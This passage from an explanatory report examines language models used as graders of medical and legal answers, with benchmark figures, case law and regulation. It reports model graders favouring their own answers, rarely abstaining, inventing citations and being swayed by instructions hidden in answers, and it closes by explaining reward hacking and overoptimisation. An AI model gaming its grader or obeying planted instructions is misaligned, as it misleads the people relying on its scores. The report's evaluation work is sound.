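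The best grader was a small model that users can run on their own computers. It did best with its reasoning mode switched off, scoring 0.851 against 0.850 for Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest general model may therefore not be the best grader for a clinic. The 0.851 is probably slightly too high, because Hisada and colleagues chose the grader using the same answers they scored it on.

A third benchmark, MedQADE, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* had ten physicians judge five models' answers to the same 200 exam-style questions. The table compares its best grader with those from the other two benchmarks.

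| Benchmark | Statistic | Physicians | Grader | What the grader had to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Balanced F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 | Individual physicians |
| JHealthBench-L | Balanced F1 | 0.756 | 0.851 | Verdicts settled after review |
| MedQADE | Cohen's kappa | 0.709 | 0.694 | Majority of ten physicians |

The MedQADE figure for physicians measures how well each one agreed with the majority of the other nine. Pairs of physicians agreed less, with an average kappa of 0.612. The same grader would seem better than a physician if it were compared with that lower figure, although it is about level with one. The 10-point lead in JHealthBench-L comes from the same uneven comparison, so it isn't evidence that its graders are better than a physician.

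A judge's score also depends on which physicians it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two groups of physicians grade the same kind of material. A GPT-5.1 judge reached a balanced F1 of 0.779 against the first group, in which 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, and 0.738 against the second, which consisted entirely of senior doctors. Seniority may not explain the difference, but a developer who reports such a score should describe the panel behind it.

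*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the physician baseline to decide whether to accept a grader. Three chief physicians each judge the same 159 answers, and the researchers score each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling ties. The grader passes if its balanced F1 reaches the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. To meet the first condition, the grader needs to score little better than the weakest of the three physicians. The second is easier to meet with a small test because the interval is wider, so a clinic that copies the rule should still compare the grader with held-out physicians, but with a fixed margin.

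### Favouritism and false certainty

The MedQADE study also tested whether models favour their own answers. Five of its nine graders had written answers to all 3,800 questions in the full benchmark. For each answer, the study compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of graders from other model families. Four of the five models accepted their own answers more often than those graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often. Graders also favoured answers from another model in their own family in five of six pairings, by 4 to 12 points.

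The outsiders were models too, so they may sometimes have been too strict when an author was right. But biases of this size can change a ranking. By the physicians' verdicts, the two best systems in the benchmark got 66.0% and 56.6% of their answers right, a gap of 9.4 points. The clinic should choose an assessor from a different family than its AI.

The physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best grader, gave a verdict on all 19,000. The two weakest models abstained most, about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

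The clinic therefore can't rely on the assessor to pass difficult cases to a physician, even if the prompt offers that option. It has to use other evidence to decide which answers need a physician's review. The physicians' own abstentions are a good place to start, because they mark the topics where a generalist's verdict isn't enough.

### Errors that no criterion covers

Suppose the answer about warfarin also tells the patient to take ibuprofen for a headache. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the rubric has no criterion about painkillers, so even a grader that applied it perfectly would still give the answer 80%. A physician can list in advance most of what a good answer needs to include, but nobody can list every false statement that an answer might contain.

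For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, including 500 from HealthBench, and had a second model insert one error into a copy of each answer. The errors came from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

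The researchers then graded both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. They counted a pair as 1 if the original scored higher, ½ if the two versions tied and 0 if the corrupted copy scored higher, so a rubric that couldn't detect the errors would average 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, meaning the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the corrupted copy. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks, and remained so on HealthBench when two other models did the grading.

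The original answer beat the version with a planted error in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected worst, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these could change treatment. Planting errors was the only way to know exactly what was wrong with each answer, but real errors may be easier or harder to detect.

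Newer benchmarks don't necessarily do better. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide review, three or more physicians adjudicated every example in three phases. Careful review improves the criteria in a rubric but doesn't add missing ones, and these rubrics averaged about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. That is probably part of the reason they did hardly better than chance in the test by Farrow and colleagues.

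Adding criteria helps only if they check the fact that is wrong. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest pairs, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers any factual error, but the grader has to recognise the error from its own knowledge. On HealthBench, general criteria averaged 0.54 and question-specific ones 0.61.

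This is a problem for the clinic, which can't have physicians write a new rubric for each of 10,000 questions a week. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research offer a possible compromise. They built a tree of more than 100 reusable yes-or-no criteria after experts had reviewed 4,000 real queries to a health assistant. A model selects the criteria relevant to each query. The resulting scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.876 with those of six other experts, compared with 0.291 for an older method that scored broad qualities. When the researchers gave the assistant unsuitable instructions or false data about the user, the score fell more than 93% of the time. However, this is an easier test than finding one wrong number, because bad inputs can spoil a whole answer.

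Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each of the 13 error types. The grader then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The second was to search for evidence on every claim in an answer. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, the search flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong. But at that rate, the clinic's physicians would have 5,500 flagged answers to read every week.

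A narrower check is more realistic. Software could extract every dose from an answer and compare it with the limits in the hospital's drug database, which would catch a hundredfold overdose without having to judge quality. The clinic can still use the rubric score to track average quality, as long as it doesn't treat a high score as proof that an answer is safe. Published figures on harm need the same caution. Agnoli and colleagues found a harmful or inaccurate claim in 22.2% of Google's summaries whose rubrics had anticipated one. That figure leaves out harmful claims that no physician had foreseen.

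### Rubrics from another country

A rubric can also penalise good advice. One HealthBench conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about chest pain, and its rubric requires the answer to give a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues translated the conversation and the rubric into Japanese and had 18 models answer three times each. None of the 54 answers met the criterion. After physicians changed the number in the rubric to 119, the correct number in Japan, 48 of the 54 met it. The score of one answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 once physicians had adapted the whole rubric.

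To measure the effect more widely, the researchers graded the same answers with the translated and the adapted rubrics on the 44 conversations that were identical in both versions. Among criteria that had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts changed too, and the figure was 25.5% for criteria that physicians had adapted specifically to Japanese healthcare. When the wording was the same, 7.3% of the verdicts changed just from grading twice.

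Average scores hardly showed any of this. Across all the conversations, the models' average rose by only 0.027, and their ranking stayed largely the same. A developer could therefore often use a translated rubric to tell which of two models is better, but a hospital could not use one to tell whether a particular answer is right for its patients.

More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were defects in HealthBench itself, unrelated to Japan. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid. In another pair, one criterion gave 7 points for stopping a medicine and the other deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. Agreement tests can't reveal such defects when physicians and graders both apply the criterion as written. Repairing and adapting the rubrics took about one physician hour per conversation, including review by two further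 physicians.

### When guidelines reverse

Medical standards are sometimes reversed. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched more than 3,000 articles in three leading journals and found 396 cases in which a trial contradicted an established practice. One well-known reversal concerns beta blockers, which slow the heart. American guidelines used to recommend them for many high-risk patients having surgery. In the POISE trial (2008), 8,351 patients received either a beta blocker or a placebo, starting shortly before surgery. The drug reduced heart attacks from 5.7% to 4.2%, but deaths rose from 2.3% to 3.1% and strokes doubled to 1.0%. Since 2014, American guidelines have advised against starting beta blockers on the day of surgery.

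A rubric from 2007 might have rewarded advice that a rubric from 2015 would penalise. A language model may also have learned the old standard. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusions. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge for some of them. Newer models will know more recent guidelines, but their training data still contain many years of the older advice.

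A benchmark doesn't change after publication unless somebody maintains it. Hisada and colleagues had to account for Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its 2026 policy on catch-up HPV vaccination, and they expect their rubrics to need periodic updates. They also kept the physicians' reasons for each revision and the sources behind the drafts.

The clinic should likewise record the guideline's name and edition next to every criterion that depends on one. When a new edition comes out, the clinic can then list the affected criteria in minutes. It should also put the relevant passage in the assessor's prompt, so that the verdict doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a suggestion that tying evaluations to specific versions of guidelines, instead of to expert opinion, might also reduce disagreement among physicians.

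### Drift in clinical prediction models

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer in models that predict a patient's risk. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models of the risk of kidney injury from one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, largely because kidney injury had become less common. The regression models drifted most, while a random forest and a neural network stayed closer to the true rates.

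Recalibration can fix this kind of drift because the patients were still in the right order. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) later proposed a test that compares several updates, from a simple correction to full retraining, and recommends the simplest one that does about as well as the others. In 2020 they added a detector that monitors calibration continuously and, after an alarm, identifies a stretch of recent data suitable for the update. Choosing the data this way addresses the mistake in the chatbot experiment described earlier, where software revised a judge's prompt using examples from before the change.

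Sudden drift can force a hospital to switch a model off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the alarm began to go off without good reason.

The clinic can borrow these methods, but the same detector would take much longer to raise an alarm there because the clinic has only 23 newly rated answers a week. Davis and colleagues could check every prediction from a kidney model, because routine blood tests show within days which patients had an injury.

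### The FDA's change plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. This requirement would make frequent updates to an AI device impractical. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

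A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the manufacturer will control those risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use.

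The plans apply only to medical devices, which are products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so whether a plan could cover an assessor depends on what the assessor is used for. An assessor that only produces the clinic's weekly quality report probably isn't a device. If a manufacturer sells a patient-facing AI that counts as a device, and a built-in assessor selects which answers patients see, the assessor is probably part of the device. The manufacturer's plan could then include recalibrating the assessor, or retraining it on new physician ratings, with a test that each new version has to pass.

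A plan couldn't cover an unannounced change by the company that hosts the underlying model, because the manufacturer has to describe changes in advance. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a plan would therefore need a model whose version it controls. It is less clear whether a plan could cover new guidelines. The plan could include a procedure for updating criteria when a named guideline changes, but if the update extended the device to new patients or a new medical purpose, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission.

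Manufacturers might also use an assessor to test updates to the AI itself. The assessor would then be part of the test protocol, so changing it could change the protocol the FDA had authorised. The safest course would be to specify a fixed version of the assessor in the plan and compare its judgements with physicians' before each use.

### Physician approval and patient outcomes

Every assessor in this section is meant to reproduce physicians' judgement of an answer. Patients care about their outcomes, which physicians can misjudge. Before the POISE trial found that starting a beta blocker shortly before surgery increased deaths and strokes, a panel of good physicians could have approved advice to do so, and an assessor that agreed with them perfectly would have approved it too.

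Physicians' judgements of care are hard to connect to patients' outcomes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to Kenyan clinics in which clinicians either had or didn't have an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, but the study found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, which makes even a real benefit difficult to detect, so this result doesn't show that the errors were harmless.

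The clinic has an outcome that is easier to count, which is operations cancelled on the day because the patient has eaten or taken the wrong medicine. Clear answers beforehand should prevent some of these cancellations. The clinic could compare cancellation rates between patients who received answers the assessor had passed and patients who received answers it had failed, leaving out any answers that a physician corrected in time. It would have to compare patients having similar operations, and it might need many months of data. If the rates were the same, the clinic should check whether its rubric rewards what helps patients prepare for surgery, even if the assessor still agrees with the physicians as well as before.

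## Assessors in law

When courts or scholars disagree about a rule, two lawyers can answer the same question in opposite ways and both deserve a good mark. The less popular view is still a sound answer if the writer argues it well, so the reasons count as well as the result.

A legal answer is also correct only for a certain place and date. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) told the models to answer under the law in force on the day of the exam, and had a law graduate check every law and precedent the models cited. About 15% of the citations of laws and 67% of the citations of precedents were false. These error rates are a reason not to grade legal reasoning by how convincing it sounds, although the models were old (the newest was OpenAI's o3).

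Lawyers disagree about marks at least as much as physicians do, as the law professors' essay grades showed. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

### How closely graders match lawyers

Nagl's review compares 19 evaluations of automatic graders for open-text legal answers. Twelve report something about how consistent the human graders were, though some do so for only part of the material. The table shows six of the 19.

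| Answers | What the grader had to match | Grader | Consistency of the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German case solutions | Average of three reviewers | .76 | .63 |
| US legal research | Majority of three attorneys | .71 to .73 | .64 |
| US law school finals | The professor's grade | .78 to .93 | One question regraded |
| Chinese practice tasks | At least three experts | .72 to .86 | .84 to .88 |
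| Thai bar exam essays | Three examiners' separate scores | .52 to .76 | .36 |
| Brazilian magistrate exams | Other models | .98 | Not reported |

The figures in the table are correlations, kappas and similar statistics, so small differences between them mean little. A perfect score on each is 1. The graders of US legal research seem to do better than the attorneys, but the comparison is uneven in the same way as in some of the medical benchmarks. The highest figure is the least informative because it measures only agreement between models.

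Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves a grader's agreement with lawyers more than anything else does. Without such a rubric or a sample solution, several open models' grades for German criminal-law answers barely correlated with the human grades. On German exams, GPT-5's agreement rose from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law when it received both the grading scheme and a sample solution. On four US finals, the professor's rubric raised the correlations from .66–.80 to .78–.93.

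The evidence points fairly clearly in one direction, but there is little of it. The German exams included only 87 scripts, 16 of them in public law, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. Task-specific rubrics also take a lot of expert time. Each of the Chinese practice tasks, including its rubric, took about three expert hours to build.

A grader using a good rubric can still miss an error that ruins the whole answer. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a model graded three model-written judgments using the examination committee's own criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A grader that adds up points for everything an answer gets right can easily give a high score despite such an error. Examiners could define these errors in advance and attach a large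 deduction to each, but the study didn't test this.

### Case solutions and court judgments

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini as a judge of German case solutions, in which the writer takes each legal requirement in turn, defines it and applies it to the facts. Each of 15 cases had three solutions, one by a person working without AI, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Each of the 45 solutions received three blind reviews. The judge was given the case and a reference solution, and scored the same ten criteria as the reviewers.

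The judge's scores correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average, with a kappa of .60 on whether a solution passed. Its average error was 2.7 points on the 18-point scale. The pass mark is 4, so an error of that size could fail a solution that the reviewers had given 6. The reviewers also differed considerably among themselves. One reviewer's marks had a reliability of .63, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of .84 for the average of three reviewers.

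The team also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer by comparing how well the judge and each reviewer matched the other reviewers' marks. On solutions written by people, the judge was comparable to three of the five reviewers, which meets the test's threshold of half. With so few reviewers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. On model-written solutions, the judge was comparable to none of the reviewers, and its correlation with them fell to .64. There were only 15 of these solutions, but they are the kind a benchmark is meant to grade.

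Six different judges ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order. This agreement supports the ranking unless the judges share a bias, which they could well do. Nagl and colleagues report that the judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results that the writer had reached by different reasoning from the reference solution.

BenGER needed lawyers to write its 15 new cases and their solutions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its rubrics from existing court judgments. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases. A language model turned each judgment into a tree, with the claim at the top and the issues it depends on below. In one case, a family sues an insurer after a death. The insurer has to pay only if the death came from a sudden, fortuitous and external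 accident, so the tree includes each of these conditions as an issue, with the court's conclusion on it.

An answer earns 5 points for predicting the court's order, up to 2 for raising the issues and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. If there are four issues below the claim, an answer that predicts the order correctly, raises three issues and reaches the court's conclusion on two of them scores 5 + 2 × 3/4 + 3 × 2/4, or 8 out of 10.

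Two groups of Korean lawyers scored 44 answers with the rubrics, and their scores agreed at .87, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at .62 to .74, and the smallest Gemma model at .20. Agreement on single issues was probably lower, because the scores appear to include the 5 points for the court's order, which require little judgement. When the model the team examined most closely disagreed with the lawyers, it usually scored the answer too high, because it accepted a legal concept that resembled the correct one.

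Lee and colleagues then trained a small model with the LEGIT score as its reward. The model reached more correct conclusions but raised fewer issues, perhaps because it learned to avoid doubtful ones, which a client may need to hear about.

LEGIT excludes cases in which the judge had discretion over the order. But its rubrics contain only one court's reasoning, so an argument the court didn't discuss gets no credit. The lawyers' agreement shows that they could tell whether an answer matched the judgment, but it doesn't show that the judgment was the only defensible one.

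### When a rubric fails a sound minority view

Suppose an exam question describes an online shop that offers a €2,000 laptop for €200 by mistake. A customer orders it and receives an automatic confirmation email. Most scholars in this invented legal system treat the email as accepting the order, so a contract exists, and the shop has to cancel it on the ground of mistake. A minority treat the email as a receipt, so no contract exists. The examiner's rubric follows the majority and gives 4 points for finding a contract and 6 for explaining how the shop can cancel it.

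One student takes the minority view. She argues that there is nothing to cancel, because the email says only that the shop has received the order, and under the shop's terms a contract begins when the goods leave the warehouse. She scores 0 out of 10 under the rubric. An assessor that applied the rubric perfectly would fail her, and a comparison with lawyers who used the same rubric would show perfect agreement.

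Under German examination law, an examiner may give a weakly argued solution fewer points, but may not mark a defensible one as wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons.

The examiner could instead award the first 4 points for the quality of the argument, whichever way it goes. The student would then have 4 out of 10, which may still be a fail. If the examiner removed the other 6 points from the total, the student would have 4 out of 4, which is full marks for a much shorter answer. Nagl therefore recommends a separate path through the rubric for each defensible solution, with steps that demand comparable work. Here the second path might cover whether the shop owes the customer anything for advertising the wrong price. If a student takes a route that no one foresaw, the script should go to the examiner.

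Another student concludes that there is no contract because he overlooked a line in the email that says "we accept your order". This mistake makes the rest of his answer wrong too. German courts don't let examiners penalise a student again for errors that follow from the first, so the grader has to judge the later steps as if his first conclusion had been correct.

Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on alternative solutions or follow-on errors. In a related Thai study, three examiners disagreed about bar exam essays on points the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's reading. The examiners were grading the same answers, so their disagreement doesn't show how the models would treat a candidate who argued for another solution.

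The missing test would take little work. A lawyer could rewrite 20 good answers so that they reach the other defensible result, and a second lawyer could confirm that they deserve the same marks as the originals. If the assessor scored the rewritten answers lower, the examiner would know before any student was affected that the scores depend partly on which result an answer reaches.

### Document review, an older example

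For more than a decade, lawyers have used assessors trained on their own judgements. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and these may be scattered among millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and a classifier learns from their decisions. In the common "continuous" form, the classifier sends the lawyers the unread documents it scores highest and learns from their new decisions. This repeats until few relevant documents turn up, and the lawyers never read the rest.

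The most important measure is recall, which *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) defines as the share of all relevant documents that the whole effort finds. Manual review needs the same check, although lawyers have usually exempted it.

Some reviews measure recall on a control set, a random sample that lawyers mark at the start and keep out of the training data. The parties in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) agreed to use control sets, according to *Case Law & Authority*, a page by the software vendor Decover. A control set has the same weakness as the clinic's anchor set, because its labels record what the lawyers thought when they marked it.

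Suppose a control set contains 100 relevant documents and the classifier finds 80 of them, a recall of 80%. Halfway through the case, the lawyers learn that executives discussed prices under the code name "Heron". Another 40 documents in the control set mention Heron. The lawyers had marked them all irrelevant, and the classifier finds only four. Recall is now 84 out of 140, or 60%, but measured with the old labels it is still 80%. The lawyers have to relabel the Heron documents in both the training data and the control set, then search the documents the classifier excluded.

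The usual test for missed documents is to sample the unread ones and measure the share that is relevant, which is called elusion. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. But in a very large collection, two percentage points is still a lot of documents, and the test doesn't check the documents lawyers did read.

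*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, uses hypothetical numbers to show how much this can matter.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Lawyers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

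With the elusion sample alone, recall seems to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. A lawyer read most of the missing documents but marked them wrongly, for instance because the instructions changed during the review. The classifier also learned from those mistakes.

The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but the studies he cites also support them. In a 2024 study of 169,000 documents, the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in the cases he lists. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample indicated 100% recall. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, the recall estimate was 64%.

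US courts have accepted technology-assisted review since *Da Silva Moore* (2012), provided that the process is reasonable and includes quality control (DLA Piper, 2026). They have been less consistent about how to test it. The three sample sizes in the table come from Magistrate Judge Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. *Informal Discovery Dispute* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a plan whose test excluded documents that had already gone through quality control, and required samples from the whole collection.

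In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), the assessor was a generative model that made the final decisions on relevance. Conventus Law reports that it needed no training set and that people checked its quality. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and other figures. The judge refused because they had not shown a specific fault in what LinkedIn had handed over. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that the order binds no other court. Under the order's reasoning, however, the party receiving the documents needs evidence that some are missing to obtain the figures that might reveal this.

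*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) observes that a party searching its own files on an opponent's behalf may have little incentive to search well. Anyone who tests an assessor and benefits from a good result has a similar conflict of interest. This is another reason to fix the samples and the pass mark in advance, as the parties do when they negotiate a protocol.

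### When the law changes

A new statute or ruling can suddenly make a stored rating wrong, as a new guideline can in medicine. Suppose an anchor set includes a question about when universities that grade exams with AI must meet the duties in the EU's AI Act. The original Act set the date at 2 August 2026, but an amendment has since moved it to 2 December 2027. An answer that gives the 2026 date should now fail, even if it was correctly rated a pass before the amendment.

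Some old ratings remain correct after the law changes. An amended statute usually applies only to events after a certain date, so a rating is still correct if the question concerns a lease or a sale from before the change. An overruled precedent invalidates more ratings, because courts usually apply the new ruling to earlier events too. Such a rating stays valid only if the question specifies the date of the answer as well as the date of the facts, as the Japanese prompts did. That works for an exam or a benchmark, but a system that advises clients has to give current law, so its assessor needs new ratings.

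When a case is overruled, searching the stored answers for its name will miss many that rely on the same rule. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court cases that Korean judgments cite for a single rule, while each judgment cites only one or two. If the answers in an anchor set cited those cases equally often, a search for one case would find only 4% to 8% of the answers that rely on the rule. As with medical guidelines, it is safer to label each criterion with its source, which in law means the legal rule, jurisdiction and date. A rubric taken from a judgment also needs review if a higher court reverses that judgment.

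### What the law allows an assessor to decide

A European university has much less freedom to let a model decide a student's grade than LinkedIn had to let one make the final decision about a document. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

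A decision may still count as automated even if a person signs it off. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a third party drew strongly on it. Nagl infers that a model's grade could also count as one if an examiner simply adopts it. German examination law goes further by requiring examiners to read every script and evaluate it themselves. An exception under the GDPR wouldn't remove that duty.

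The AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and show that the systems are accurate and hard to manipulate. A university that uses one will have to tell candidates and appoint a competent person with the authority to overrule it. These duties now start on 2 December 2027. Systems built and used solely for research are exempt. A tool that only prepares a human evaluation may fall outside the high-risk class, but Nagl thinks a tool that proposes a grade probably won't.

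### Feedback, benchmarks and grades

Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using automatic graders for benchmarks and for feedback on practice answers, but only as assistants to the examiner when the work counts for credit. He builds such graders and led the work on BenGER, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

The main argument for using models to give law students feedback is that the stakes are low. A student who gets a wrong comment on a practice essay can ask a tutor, and most law students otherwise get little feedback before the real exam. But nobody has shown that feedback from a model improves legal skills, and a model that grades generously may give weak students false confidence.

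Averaging across a benchmark cancels out some grading errors, but not a consistent bias. If a grader undervalues alternative solutions, it will underrate a system that argues original positions in every case. BenGER's weaker results on model-written solutions are a reason to have lawyers rate a sample from each system before trusting a close ranking.

For grades that count, the conclusion seems right even without the legal limits. An average error of 2.7 points is too large near a pass mark of 4, and candidates have a strong motive to cheat. In one study that Nagl cites, instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average.

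An assistant can still help examiners catch errors, though it saves little time if they have to read every script anyway. When researchers reviewed the largest differences between a model's grades and the professors' on US finals, they found that both had made mistakes. Examiners should form a view before seeing the model's grade, for the same reason that the clinic's physicians rate blind. No one has yet tested whether examiners notice when a model grades a law script wrongly but with high confidence. A law faculty could test this by giving examiners some scripts with deliberately wrong proposed grades and counting how many they correct.

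## Using assessors to train and oversee stronger systems

So far, the clinic has used its assessor only to measure answers. It could also train its AI on the assessor's scores, or have the AI write several drafts and send the patient the one that scores highest. Either way, the answers would start to depend on the assessor's errors. The 85% agreement with physicians was measured on ordinary answers, and it doesn't carry over to answers picked for their scores.

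### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a draft's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if we choose the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, its score will average about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

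Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that score is real. With *s* for the score, *q* for quality and *e* for error, it is

$$E[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

The two variances are equal, so the clinic gains 1.25 units of quality on average, and the other 1.25 units of the chosen draft's score are error. Choosing is still worthwhile, since the clinic would have gained only 1.77 units even with a perfect assessor. But scores that are right on average across all the drafts are 1.25 units too high, on average, for the drafts patients receive.

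In this simple case, more drafts always mean better answers, but quality rises only half as much as the scores do. Quality falls only if some of the errors are systematic. Suppose one draft in 100 has a flaw that the assessor mistakes for a strength. Such a draft always gets the highest score, although its quality is 2 units below average.

| Drafts to choose from | Average score, random errors only | Average quality, random errors only | Average quality with the rare flaw |
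|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | −1.69 |

About three of the clinic's 300 test answers would have this flaw. The assessor could misjudge all three and still agree with the physicians on 85% of answers. But if the clinic used the assessor to choose from 64 drafts, it would send a flawed one almost half the time. Training the AI on the assessor's scores can do more damage, because the AI learns to produce the flaw more often.

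### What happens to quality during training

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the people. It labelled comparisons, the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then they optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and later fell. For the best of *n* drafts, it followed

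$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α sets the early improvement and β the later damage. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

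Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its usual answers had about the same effect as stopping the training early.

Developers now often train on rubrics instead, giving the system points for each criterion that a grader marks as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The system can learn to raise its score by exploiting the bias, which is consistent across answers, but not the noise, which varies from one answer to the next.

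*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a cheap training judge with one that costs 20 times as much. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score from the expensive judge fell 22 points from its peak while the score from the cheap judge kept rising. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29% to as much as 44%, whereas it would have stayed constant if the cheap judge had merely been lenient.

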